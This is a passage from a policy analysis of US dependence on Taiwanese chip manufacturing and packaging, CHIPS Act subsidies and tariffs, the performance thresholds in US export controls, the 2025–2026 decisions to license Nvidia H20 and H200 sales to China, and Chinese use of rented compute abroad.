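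5. They cost less than the loss they insure against.

Few people dispute the first three. The fifth is easier to defend than it once was. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points in their early years, and by three to four points later on. On its revenue of $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, two to three points would be about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter, which covers plants in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona. Losing the world's main source of AI chips for even a month would cost far more. Taxpayers also pay part of the cost of the factories through subsidies, but the order of magnitude is clear enough.

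The fourth premise is the weak one, because a factory for logic dies does not make finished chips. Very roughly:

chips available in a crisis = the smallest of (logic dies, sets of memory, packaging slots)

If American factories supply 20% of the dies the country needs but none of the packaging, a blockade leaves it with no new chips. The next billion dollars should then go to packaging. The country also depends on foreign suppliers for memory, since two of the three makers are South Korean. SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Indiana from 2028. American plants would still need Dutch lithography machines, although an installed machine keeps working for years if someone can service it.

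TSMC's Arizona plants also depend on Taiwan for new technology, because the company develops its processes there and starts each new one there. According to Focus Taiwan, five of its Taiwanese factories were due to begin volume production at 2 nanometres in 2026, when Arizona was still making 4-nanometre chips. If a war cut off the engineers in Hsinchu, the Arizona plants could probably keep running their existing processes, but it is much less certain that they could move to the next generation.

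### Where export controls fit in

None of those five premises is about selling chips to China. Denying chips to China does not by itself reduce American reliance on Taiwan. An H200 that goes to Ohio instead of China helps with the shortage, but it still comes from Taiwan, and a blockade would still stop the next one.

Defenders of the controls can reply that the factories will take a decade to build, and that the country will be vulnerable in the meantime. If supplies from Taiwan stopped in 2029, each side would have to rely on the chips it had installed and those it could still make, and the controls would ensure that China entered the crisis with fewer chips.

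An example with invented numbers helps show which controls this reply supports. Suppose the United States has 10 million advanced chips installed and China has 2 million when Taiwan's output stops. American factories then add half a million a year and Chinese factories add a million. Ignoring chips that wear out, China would catch up in 16 years. If the United States had earlier sold China another 4 million chips, it would take 8 years. If it had instead sold China enough machines to raise Chinese output to 3 million chips a year, it would take a little over 3 years. The reply therefore supports controls on chip-making equipment more strongly than controls on chips, because a chip sale adds to China's stock only once, while a machine keeps adding to it each year of a crisis, when America's own supply is lowest.

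This reply is the race argument applied to a war over Taiwan. It gives a good reason to keep China behind while factories are being built, though the controls themselves don't add manufacturing capacity.

Some also worry that the controls raise the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Before the controls, a war that destroyed TSMC's factories would have deprived Chinese AI companies of their best chips too. China has less to lose from such a war if it can buy less from Taiwan. I would not put much weight on this, because a decision to invade depends on far more than AI chips, and China still buys large numbers of other chips from the island.

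Many Taiwanese speak of a "silicon shield", meaning that the world's need for their chips deters an attack and gives the United States a reason to help. Each plant that opens in Arizona might weaken that protection. Asked about this in July 2026, Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that TSMC had announced 16 chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and that the United States would never have as many, according to *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026). This should reassure Taiwan, but it also suggests that the United States will remain dependent on Taiwanese factories.

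### Subsidies and the stake in Intel

About $39 billion of the CHIPS Act's $52 billion is for manufacturing incentives. The Biden administration awarded TSMC $6.6 billion from that $39 billion. The law also created a tax credit for chip factories. In 2025, Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of the investment for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. The credit is worth more than the grants. On the $65 billion that TSMC had pledged when it received its grant, a 35% credit would come to nearly $23 billion if all the spending qualified.

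In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of this was CHIPS Act money that the government had awarded but not yet paid, so the deal gave Intel little new money. Intel is the only American-owned company already making logic chips at the leading edge (Elon Musk's Terafab is still a plan), so the stake addresses the problem of foreign control, which TSMC's US plants leave unsolved. But government ownership doesn't bring in customers, and Intel needs large outside orders to justify its newest factories.

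The government has used similar tools for rare earths. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without the guarantee, a Chinese producer could cut prices until the mine closed. Policy on older chips has moved more slowly. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative announced a new tariff on older Chinese chips but set it at zero until June 2027.

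### The chip tariff and the agreement with Taiwan

During a shortage, a tariff meant to make domestic chips more competitive with imports mostly makes data centres more expensive, because there are few domestic chips to switch to. The tariff that President Trump imposed in January 2026 avoids this problem because it hardly affects American buyers. It adds 25% to the price of a narrow class of AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, but exempts chips for American data centres, research and start-ups. It falls mainly on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China, so it makes sense as a source of revenue but gives companies little reason to build American chip factories.

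A wider semiconductor tariff could reduce supply-chain dependence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that one is coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

The January 2026 agreement with Taiwan shows how such an exemption would work. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and offered chipmakers a quota free of chip tariffs. A company building an American plant may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times once the plant is finished. The owner of a plant designed for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000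 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards.

The quota rewards companies for building American plants, but its value depends on a broad tariff that is not yet in place. When a company finishes its plant, its import allowance falls by the plant's capacity, so it can still supply the American market with as much as before. But a company that expects the plant to run at a loss might delay finishing it.

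It is hard to tell how much the agreement has achieved. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents TSMC's July pledge as a result of the agreement. The Independent's *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking* (2026) credits Biden's CHIPS Act with funding the newest plant. Wei thanked the US government for its support but gave demand from American customers as his reason. TSMC bought its Arizona land two years before the CHIPS Act passed, so at least some of the building would have happened without either policy. The Taipei Times's *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026) reported that in September Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce a further $20 billion to $30 billion of investment under the agreement.

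### What Arizona makes now

TSMC has pledged $265 billion for Arizona, which the Commerce Department expects to produce 12 chip and packaging plants. EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026) reports that the White House gave the figure as $365 billion on 5 December 2026. El Folio's *Trump inicia obras de TSMC en Arizona con Nvidia bajo lupa* (2026) reports that TSMC corrected the President's number. The pledge is more than four times TSMC's capital budget for 2026, which is $60 billion to $64 billion. In July, TSMC's Wei said that when the new plants open would depend on the market.

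Most of the site is still under construction:

| Arizona plant | State in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| First (4 nm) | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second (3 nm) | Built and receiving equipment; production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third (2 nm and later) | Under construction; equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December |
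| First advanced packaging plant | Preparatory work under way in July |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the third plant. In October, TSMC brought forward production at the second plant, according to *台积电法说会* (张), a Chinese account of its earnings call. *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona after a week* (Associated Press, 2026) covers the start of the fifth plant.

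The first plant's yield, the share of good chips per wafer, matches that of TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and the company expected the plant's output to grow by 80% in 2026. By July it was making the processors for Nvidia's GB300, one of the best AI chips on sale. But it also supplies phone makers, and AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) roughly indicates how much of its output goes to Apple.

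Finished AI chips still come from Taiwan, even when their dies are made in Arizona. Saleem reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026) that the Arizona dies are flown across the Pacific for packaging, and James found in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (2026) that this was true of every Blackwell die from the plant. None of Nvidia's Arizona-made chips were therefore packaged in the United States in the summer of 2026, and a blockade of Taiwan would have cut off their supply along with the rest.

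In June, TSMC and Amkor (2026) announced a ten-year agreement for TSMC to buy advanced packaging in Arizona from Amkor, an American company. When Amkor broke ground on its plant there in October 2025, it planned to start production in early 2028. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Intel's method.

### How large the American share could become

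Lutnick says the United States made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips Americans used when Trump took office in January 2025, and that the share is heading for 40% and then 50%. Trump has spoken of "50 percent of the chip market" by the time he leaves office in January 2029. Forecasts from Taiwan are much lower. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the United States to have about 15% of production below 5 nanometres in 2030 and about 20% by 2036, with the rest in Taiwan, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026) reports that Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029.

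Both Taiwanese forecasts predate TSMC's extra $100 billion investment. The investment probably makes little difference for 2030, since a plant that starts construction in 2027 would only just be opening by then.

The figures disagree partly because they are shares of different totals. Lutnick's percentage is a share of the chips Americans use, while the ministry's is a share of all the chips the two places make. Suppose Americans use 40% of those chips, and every chip from Arizona goes to an American buyer. A 15% share of production would then cover 37.5% of American use, close to Lutnick's first target. Reaching his 50% would take a 20% share of production, which the ministry expects around 2036. Trump's claim is about the whole market, so the difference in totals doesn't reconcile it with the ministry's figures.

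Wei expects TSMC's Arizona site to hold about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once the whole site is finished, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, but he has set no date for completion. None of the three figures includes packaging. On present plans, American reliance on Taiwan should begin to fall around 2028, when the first packaging plant opens, but it will still be large in the mid-2030s.

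### Exporting American AI

Another policy aims to make other countries depend on the United States, rather than to reduce US dependence on them. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which is meant to win foreign buyers before Chinese firms do. Groups of companies put together complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, and the groups Commerce selects get priority for government loans and guarantees as well as diplomatic help. The order set aside no new money. Commerce began consulting companies on the details in October 2025.

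A complete package is convenient for the buyer, but it lets a single foreign government withhold the buyer's next chips, cloud service and model. The US government has done little to reassure such buyers. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and dropped it four months later, and its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models cut off allies along with everyone else.

Instead of buying the whole package, a cautious buyer can buy Nvidia chips, install them in its own data centre and run an open-weight model that nobody can take back. It would still depend on American designs for its next chips, but Washington could no longer quickly switch off its AI. The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a package that requires closed American models may push some of these buyers towards the models the programme is meant to displace.

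The programme also works against the effort to rely less on Taiwan. Each of its packages includes AI chips, and for the next few years nearly all of those chips will go through the same Taiwanese packaging lines where orders for American data centres are waiting.

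## Which chips are controlled, and the decisions to sell slower ones to China

Whether a chip can be exported to a customer in China depends first on its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Since October 2023, BIS has based its definition of "advanced AI chip" on these two numbers, which exporters can check against a data sheet.

### How the rule measures a chip

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of the numbers it works with:

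TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each number

In the legal text, the formula for this is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. A "Mac" is a multiplication and an addition done together, so the formula multiplies by 2 to count both operations, as chipmakers do in their specifications. The exporter uses the theoretical peak speed and ignores the higher speeds Nvidia quotes for "sparse" data, in which many numbers are zero.

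An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, more than twice its speed in real use. Its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but 1,979 × 8 gives about the same result, so a chip's TPP doesn't rise just because it uses less precise numbers. If two formats give different results, the higher one counts. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so its TPP is the same.

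Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors that factories use at about 16 nanometres and below. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote entry 3A090 of the control list as two simplified paragraphs, .a for the strongest chips and .b for the next tier. A data-centre chip is on the list if it meets both conditions in any row:

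| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density test exists to stop designers from splitting a powerful processor into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, that customers could combine. A 200-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 2,300 has a density of 11.5 and falls under 3A090.a. To stay off the list, its designer would have to spread the same performance over at least 720 square millimetres and pay for more than three times as much silicon.

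Nvidia did almost exactly that with the H20. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 2,370, and its 814-square-millimetre die brings its density down to 2.9. It therefore does not meet the full criteria in any row of the table, falling short by about 1% on TPP and 9% on density.

### From the A100 to the H20

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design around the rules. The original rule of October 2022 covered chips with a processing performance of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS had evidently based these thresholds on the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, which just met both. Nvidia reduced the speed of the connection between chips, kept the processing performance the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

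| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Slower links cause the most delay when thousands of chips train one model, because the chips have to exchange results after every step. Good software can make up for some of the delay. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote its own communication code to compensate for the slower links.

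In 2023 BIS dropped the condition on the speed of links between chips and tightened the one on computing performance. Nvidia responded by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity on an H100 die and restoring the full link speed. It also reduced the performance of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, whose total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300 was above the 4,800 threshold for gaming chips. The version for China, the 4090D, had a TPP of about 4,700.

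Any published performance limit gives Nvidia a reason to sell chips just below it, where no licence is needed. Disabling part of a finished design costs little, and a chip any slower would give up performance for no legal benefit. BIS could use a vaguer standard, such as "chips useful for frontier AI", but then exporters couldn't tell whether they needed a licence until they asked.

BIS has also had trouble with customers who conceal what they are ordering. Dies that TSMC made for a Chinese design firm turned up in Huawei's processors. A foundry that makes only the die also may not know how fast the packaged chip will be. In January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that an advanced logic die falls under 3A090.a. The presumption no longer applies if BIS has approved the designer, or if a trusted manufacturer or packager confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors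 (an H100 has 80 billion). BIS corrected part of the text within a month, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption.

### Memory speed, which TPP leaves out

An H100 has almost seven times the TPP of an H20. That is a fair comparison for training but a poor one for running a model, because the chip has to read all the weights from memory to generate each token.

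Take a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, which fits on any of the three Hopper chips. The memory sets a ceiling on how fast one user can get an answer:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

For the H100 this is 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48 tokens a second. The H20 reaches 57 and the H200 69. A Chinese company that serves one user at a time would be better off with the H20 than with the H100, which the rule was meant to keep from it.

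Companies normally serve many users at once, and each pass through the weights produces a token for every user, so arithmetic speed matters more. Each token of this model takes 140 billion operations, and the H20's 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second allow about 2,100 tokens a second in total. Arithmetic speed limits the H20 beyond roughly 37 simultaneous users, while an H100 reaches that point at nearly 300. Long conversations favour the H20 again, because the chip also has to reread its stored notes on each conversation from memory. The H20 is therefore weak for training but respectable for running software agents, which produce a lot of text and carry long histories.

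BIS left memory out of the chip thresholds in 2023. It first addressed the gap in its April 2025 letter to Nvidia, which covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. BIS added a limit on memory bandwidth to its published licensing policy in January 2026.

### Controls on memory and on tools

BIS separately controls chip parts and chipmaking machines, because a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy an H200 might try to build its own. HBM has been controlled since December 2024 under 3A090.c, and a stack needs a licence if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack, the generation used in the H100, delivers around 800 gigabytes a second from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. The limit covered every kind of HBM in production at the time, so it leaves much less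 room to design a product that falls just below it.

The control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) does not apply to HBM that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor. An H20 carries 96 gigabytes of memory that Huawei could not legally buy separately. Selling finished chips to China therefore eases the shortage that the control is meant to create, but only for the companies that buy those chips.

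BIS controls chip-making equipment in two ways. It lists machines by their physical capabilities, such as how precisely a lithography tool aligns one layer with the next. It also requires a licence to send even an unlisted American item to a Chinese plant if the exporter knows that the plant makes advanced chips, meaning logic with three-dimensional transistors, flash memory with 128 or more layers, or the denser kinds of DRAM, from which manufacturers build HBM. BIS also restricts what American engineers may do for such plants. A manufacturer that makes older chips in one building and advanced ones in the next can still order equipment for the first, and the exporter then has to take the buyer's word for where a machine will go.

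### The H20 decisions of 2025

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without an individual licence until April 2025, when Commerce began requiring one. Nvidia could then no longer ship the large stock it had built up for Chinese customers. In July the company said US officials had assured it that it would get licences. Moolenaar promised to ask Commerce for an explanation and argued that the H20 had "played a significant role" in the rise of companies like DeepSeek, Wccftech reported. Commerce granted the licences in August in return for 15% of the revenue.

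Commerce Secretary Lutnick explained the policy by saying that Washington should sell China enough chips for its developers to become addicted to American technology, while keeping the best ones back. Chinese officials reacted badly to this. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October.

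The 15% share also raised a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The next deal avoided both prohibitions by collecting the money when the chips entered the US.

### The H200 deal and its conditions

According to JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. Five weeks later BIS moved both chips to case-by-case review. Trump's January chip tariff uses the same performance thresholds as BIS's revised policy, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

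The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia therefore has to bring the H200 from Taiwan to the United States and pay the 25% tariff before shipping it to China. While the chips are in the United States, an American laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from each batch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security set these further conditions:

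- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
- It was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- Shipments of it to China come to no more than half of what the maker has shipped to American customers.
- Filling the Chinese order will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from one.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the applicant names any remote users from China and six other countries.
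- The sale does not break the existing bans on military users and uses.

The limits in the first condition seem to be based more on AMD's specifications than on Nvidia's. AMD's MI325X is just inside both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, while Nvidia's H200 is well inside them. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, is far outside them, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s.

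The second and third conditions discourage designers from making chips for China that fall just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. Although it loosened the controls, the rule was better drafted in this respect than the earlier ones that tightened them. A new chip with a TPP of 20,999 would not qualify, because it was not on sale in January 2026. A version made only for China would also be excluded, because sales to China are capped at half of American sales and it would have none.

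The remaining conditions are harder to check. BIS can compare an exporter's figures for American sales with its accounts, but it can't easily tell whether a wafer at TSMC would otherwise have been used to make chips for American customers. Once the chips are installed in China, the Chinese company that operates them is responsible for screening users.

### How many chips China was allowed, and how many it got

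In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce's licensing records, which the department normally keeps confidential. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved about a quarter of them, 879,868 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). That total is close to the ceiling of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents that Khawam had reported in January, so the volume cap may have limited approvals as much as the review of individual buyers did.

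The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, objected in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to such companies. The four allocations add up to 31% of the total approved, but most of the approved chips had not reached the mainland. Some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, which weakens the charge that officials ignored the list.

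A more direct complaint concerns how BIS reached its decisions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Quick decisions can still be careful, but under case-by-case review the outcome depends on staff judgement, so pressure from above matters more than it would under a rule that required refusal. In its defence, Commerce says the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants.

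Very few of these chips reached Chinese data centres, mainly because of Beijing. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports were "trivial" and that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

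China had begun to issue its own import licences case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could bring in a small part of its American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, and had to keep the rest outside the mainland. Most of those were kept in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting there, two people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

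On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

That revenue of $2.4 billion seems too low for the estimated stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, it would cover 80,000 chips, and the price would have to be $4,000 for it to cover all 600,000. Sales in earlier quarters can't account for the rest, because Kessler said in July that hardly any chips had arrived. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the stock as sold, or the estimate may be too high. The best guess for late 2026 is that BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 chips, several hundred thousand had reached Hong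 Kong, and Chinese companies had received some tens of thousands on the mainland.

### The case for selling

Trump's own reasons were that the sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The benefit to taxpayers is real but small. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips yields at most $600 million. Jobs are a weaker reason, because the factories are in Taiwan. The strategic case does not depend on either, and runs as follows:

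1. Chinese companies will build AI in any case, on American chips or on Chinese ones.
2. Each American chip they buy takes an order away from Huawei.
3. Engineers who use Nvidia's chips write for Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive to leave.
4. Beijing will let that reliance grow.
5. The chips on offer are too old to cost the United States its lead.

Kessler said in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

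The second premise fails while chips are scarce. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H200 sold to Tencent takes nothing from Huawei and simply adds to China's total:

compute added = American chips sold − Chinese chips that go unmade as a result

Prices suggest that the second term was close to zero in 2026. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by late October a mainland seller was quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip H200 server, and that a university's procurement result that month listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each (over $60,000). One quote and one purchase are thin evidence, but prices don't get that high when buyers have a good alternative. The premise would be much stronger if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell.

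The sellers have a point on the third premise. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has gained libraries, tools and skilled users over almost twenty years. Most researchers write in a higher-level framework such as PyTorch, which can in principle run on Huawei's chips too, but the code that makes a large training run fast and keeps it from crashing is specific to the hardware. Running a finished model on different chips is easier than training one on them. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly gave up on training a model with Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's, while still using Huawei's to run it. Zhipu's GLM-5 shows that a determined developer can do without American chips, although Zhipu had little choice, since BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

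Beijing has contradicted the fourth premise. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) notes that in December 2025, days after Trump announced the sales, Sacks, who had argued for them, said China was "rejecting" the H200. The rejection lends some support to the second and third premises, because a government that expected Huawei to win customers on merit would have little need to hold American chips in Hong Kong. Sacks may therefore have been right about what Chinese companies would do if they could choose freely, but Beijing was never going to let them.

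### The case against

Opponents of the sales argue from four premises:

1. Chinese developers are short of compute, and an H200 is far better than what they can buy at home.
2. Some of the added compute will serve the Chinese military, directly or through companies that work with it.
3. The licence conditions cannot prevent this.
4. China will stop buying as soon as its own chips are good enough, so the United States gets no lasting influence in return.

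In a letter to Lutnick about the H200 decision, Moolenaar objected to giving China "potentially millions of chips that are generations beyond its domestic capabilities". He added that even Huawei's flagship chip appeared to come from Taiwan and South Korea (Moolenaar, House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). If so, Chinese factories were further behind than Huawei's products suggested, and foreign chips would fill a larger gap.

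People in the industry were less worried. They told the Wall Street Journal that the H200 was unlikely to change the balance because American companies were moving on to newer systems such as Nvidia's Rubin, according to GovConWire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push*. Both views can be right, since the H200 is an old chip for Microsoft but a large improvement for Baidu. Moolenaar's comparison is the relevant one for the controls, because how much the sales would shorten China's delay depends on what Baidu could otherwise buy.

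Some prominent figures support the military premise. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said China would probably overtake the United States if Nvidia's chips "were sold freely" to it. The January rule capped the volume of sales, so his warning applies better to a future without a cap.

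Mast also calls Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The label concerns a company's connections and doesn't show where a particular chip goes. Most of Tencent's computing presumably serves games, advertising and chat, but computing power is easy to reassign. A company can lend its ordinary chips to an army project for a month without moving any hardware, so an inspector who found the H200s where the licence placed them would learn very little about what they were computing. The conditions can control how many chips China gets but do little to control how it uses them, which makes the third premise the strongest of the four.

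The fourth premise is a forecast, and China's conduct supports it. But if Chinese chips stay several years behind, China's AI companies may press Beijing to let in more American chips. Beijing already made a small concession in August, when it admitted the first batches.

### Telling dependence from stockpiling

Sales figures can't show whether selling H200s to China makes it dependent on US chips, because supporters and opponents of the sales both expect large orders. If Beijing lifted its limits and Chinese companies bought a million H200s, supporters would call this dependence, and opponents would say that China was stocking up before it stopped buying US chips.

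Time gives a better measure. A buyer is exposed to a cut-off for as long as it would take to switch supplier, less the time its stock would last:

exposure = months needed to switch − months of stock

A hypothetical company installs 5,000 chips a month and would need 24 months to move its work to Huawei. If it had no stock, a ban on American chips would leave it short for 24 months. If Nvidia had first sold it 60,000 chips at once, a year's supply, the shortage would last 12 months. Lutnick's strategy works only if having good American chips leads the company to postpone the move to Huawei for longer than the stock lasts. Otherwise, the sale makes the company less dependent. A long enough postponement is more likely with small, regular deliveries than with one large shipment before an expected ban.

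Buying patterns would help to show whether a company is stockpiling chips or depends on them. A company that is stockpiling buys ahead of its needs, and its orders jump when a ban looks likely, while a dependent one installs what it buys and reorders at a steady rate. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong look like a stockpile, but they are weak evidence of the buyers' intentions because Beijing was holding the chips back.

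Software would be better evidence of whether Chinese companies plan to leave Nvidia. A company that plans to leave pays engineers to keep a second version of its code working on Chinese chips, even though that version earns nothing today. If Alibaba and ByteDance let those versions lapse after H200s became easy to buy, the sales would be creating dependence. If new Chinese models kept supporting Huawei chips on the day of release, or the companies placed long-term orders for Huawei chips alongside H200s, that would indicate they were treating Nvidia as a temporary supplier.

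An interruption in supply would give the best evidence of dependence on American chips. After a cut-off, a dependent company delays its models or pays almost anything for substitutes, and it returns to the old supplier when sales resume. The H20 ban of 2025 came close to such a test, but Beijing discouraged purchases once the chip was available again. Nvidia's halt in November 2026 is no better a test, because the mainland had received so few H200s that losing the supply changed little. As long as Beijing decides how many American chips its companies may import, their orders will mostly reflect government policy.

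## Smuggled and rented chips: owning versus using

Chinese companies also use American chips that neither government has approved for import. Some buy smuggled chips, while others rent computing time in data centres outside China, which American law mostly allowed until November 2026.

A company can get value from a chip in three ways, and different rules apply to each:

| | Example | US chip rules |
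|---|---|---|
| Owning the chip | A Chinese company installs H200s in Shenzhen, or buys them for its subsidiary in Malaysia | The seller needs a licence |
| Using it remotely | A Chinese developer trains a model on chips that a Malaysian company owns | No general licence requirement until 19 November 2026; since then, one for large amounts |
| Benefiting from its output | A programmer in Shanghai uses answers from a model running in Virginia | None (controls on models are a separate matter) |

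The Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese because BIS goes by where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

A company that rents chips to run its model loses that service when its access is cut off, but a developer that has finished training a model on rented chips keeps the weights. Rental therefore gives the United States some leverage over the running of Chinese models, but very little over models that have finished training.

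### Why renting abroad was lawful

A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia sends in data and programs and gets back results, while the chips stay there. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS's long-standing view that using cloud software is not an export also covered rented computing capacity.

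A Malaysian company could buy H200s without a licence and rent them to a developer in Beijing, even while BIS was refusing to let Nvidia sell that developer the same chips. The parties still had to comply with sanctions lists and the bans on military uses. Beyond those limits, a ban on shipments restricted only who could own the chips and where they could be located.

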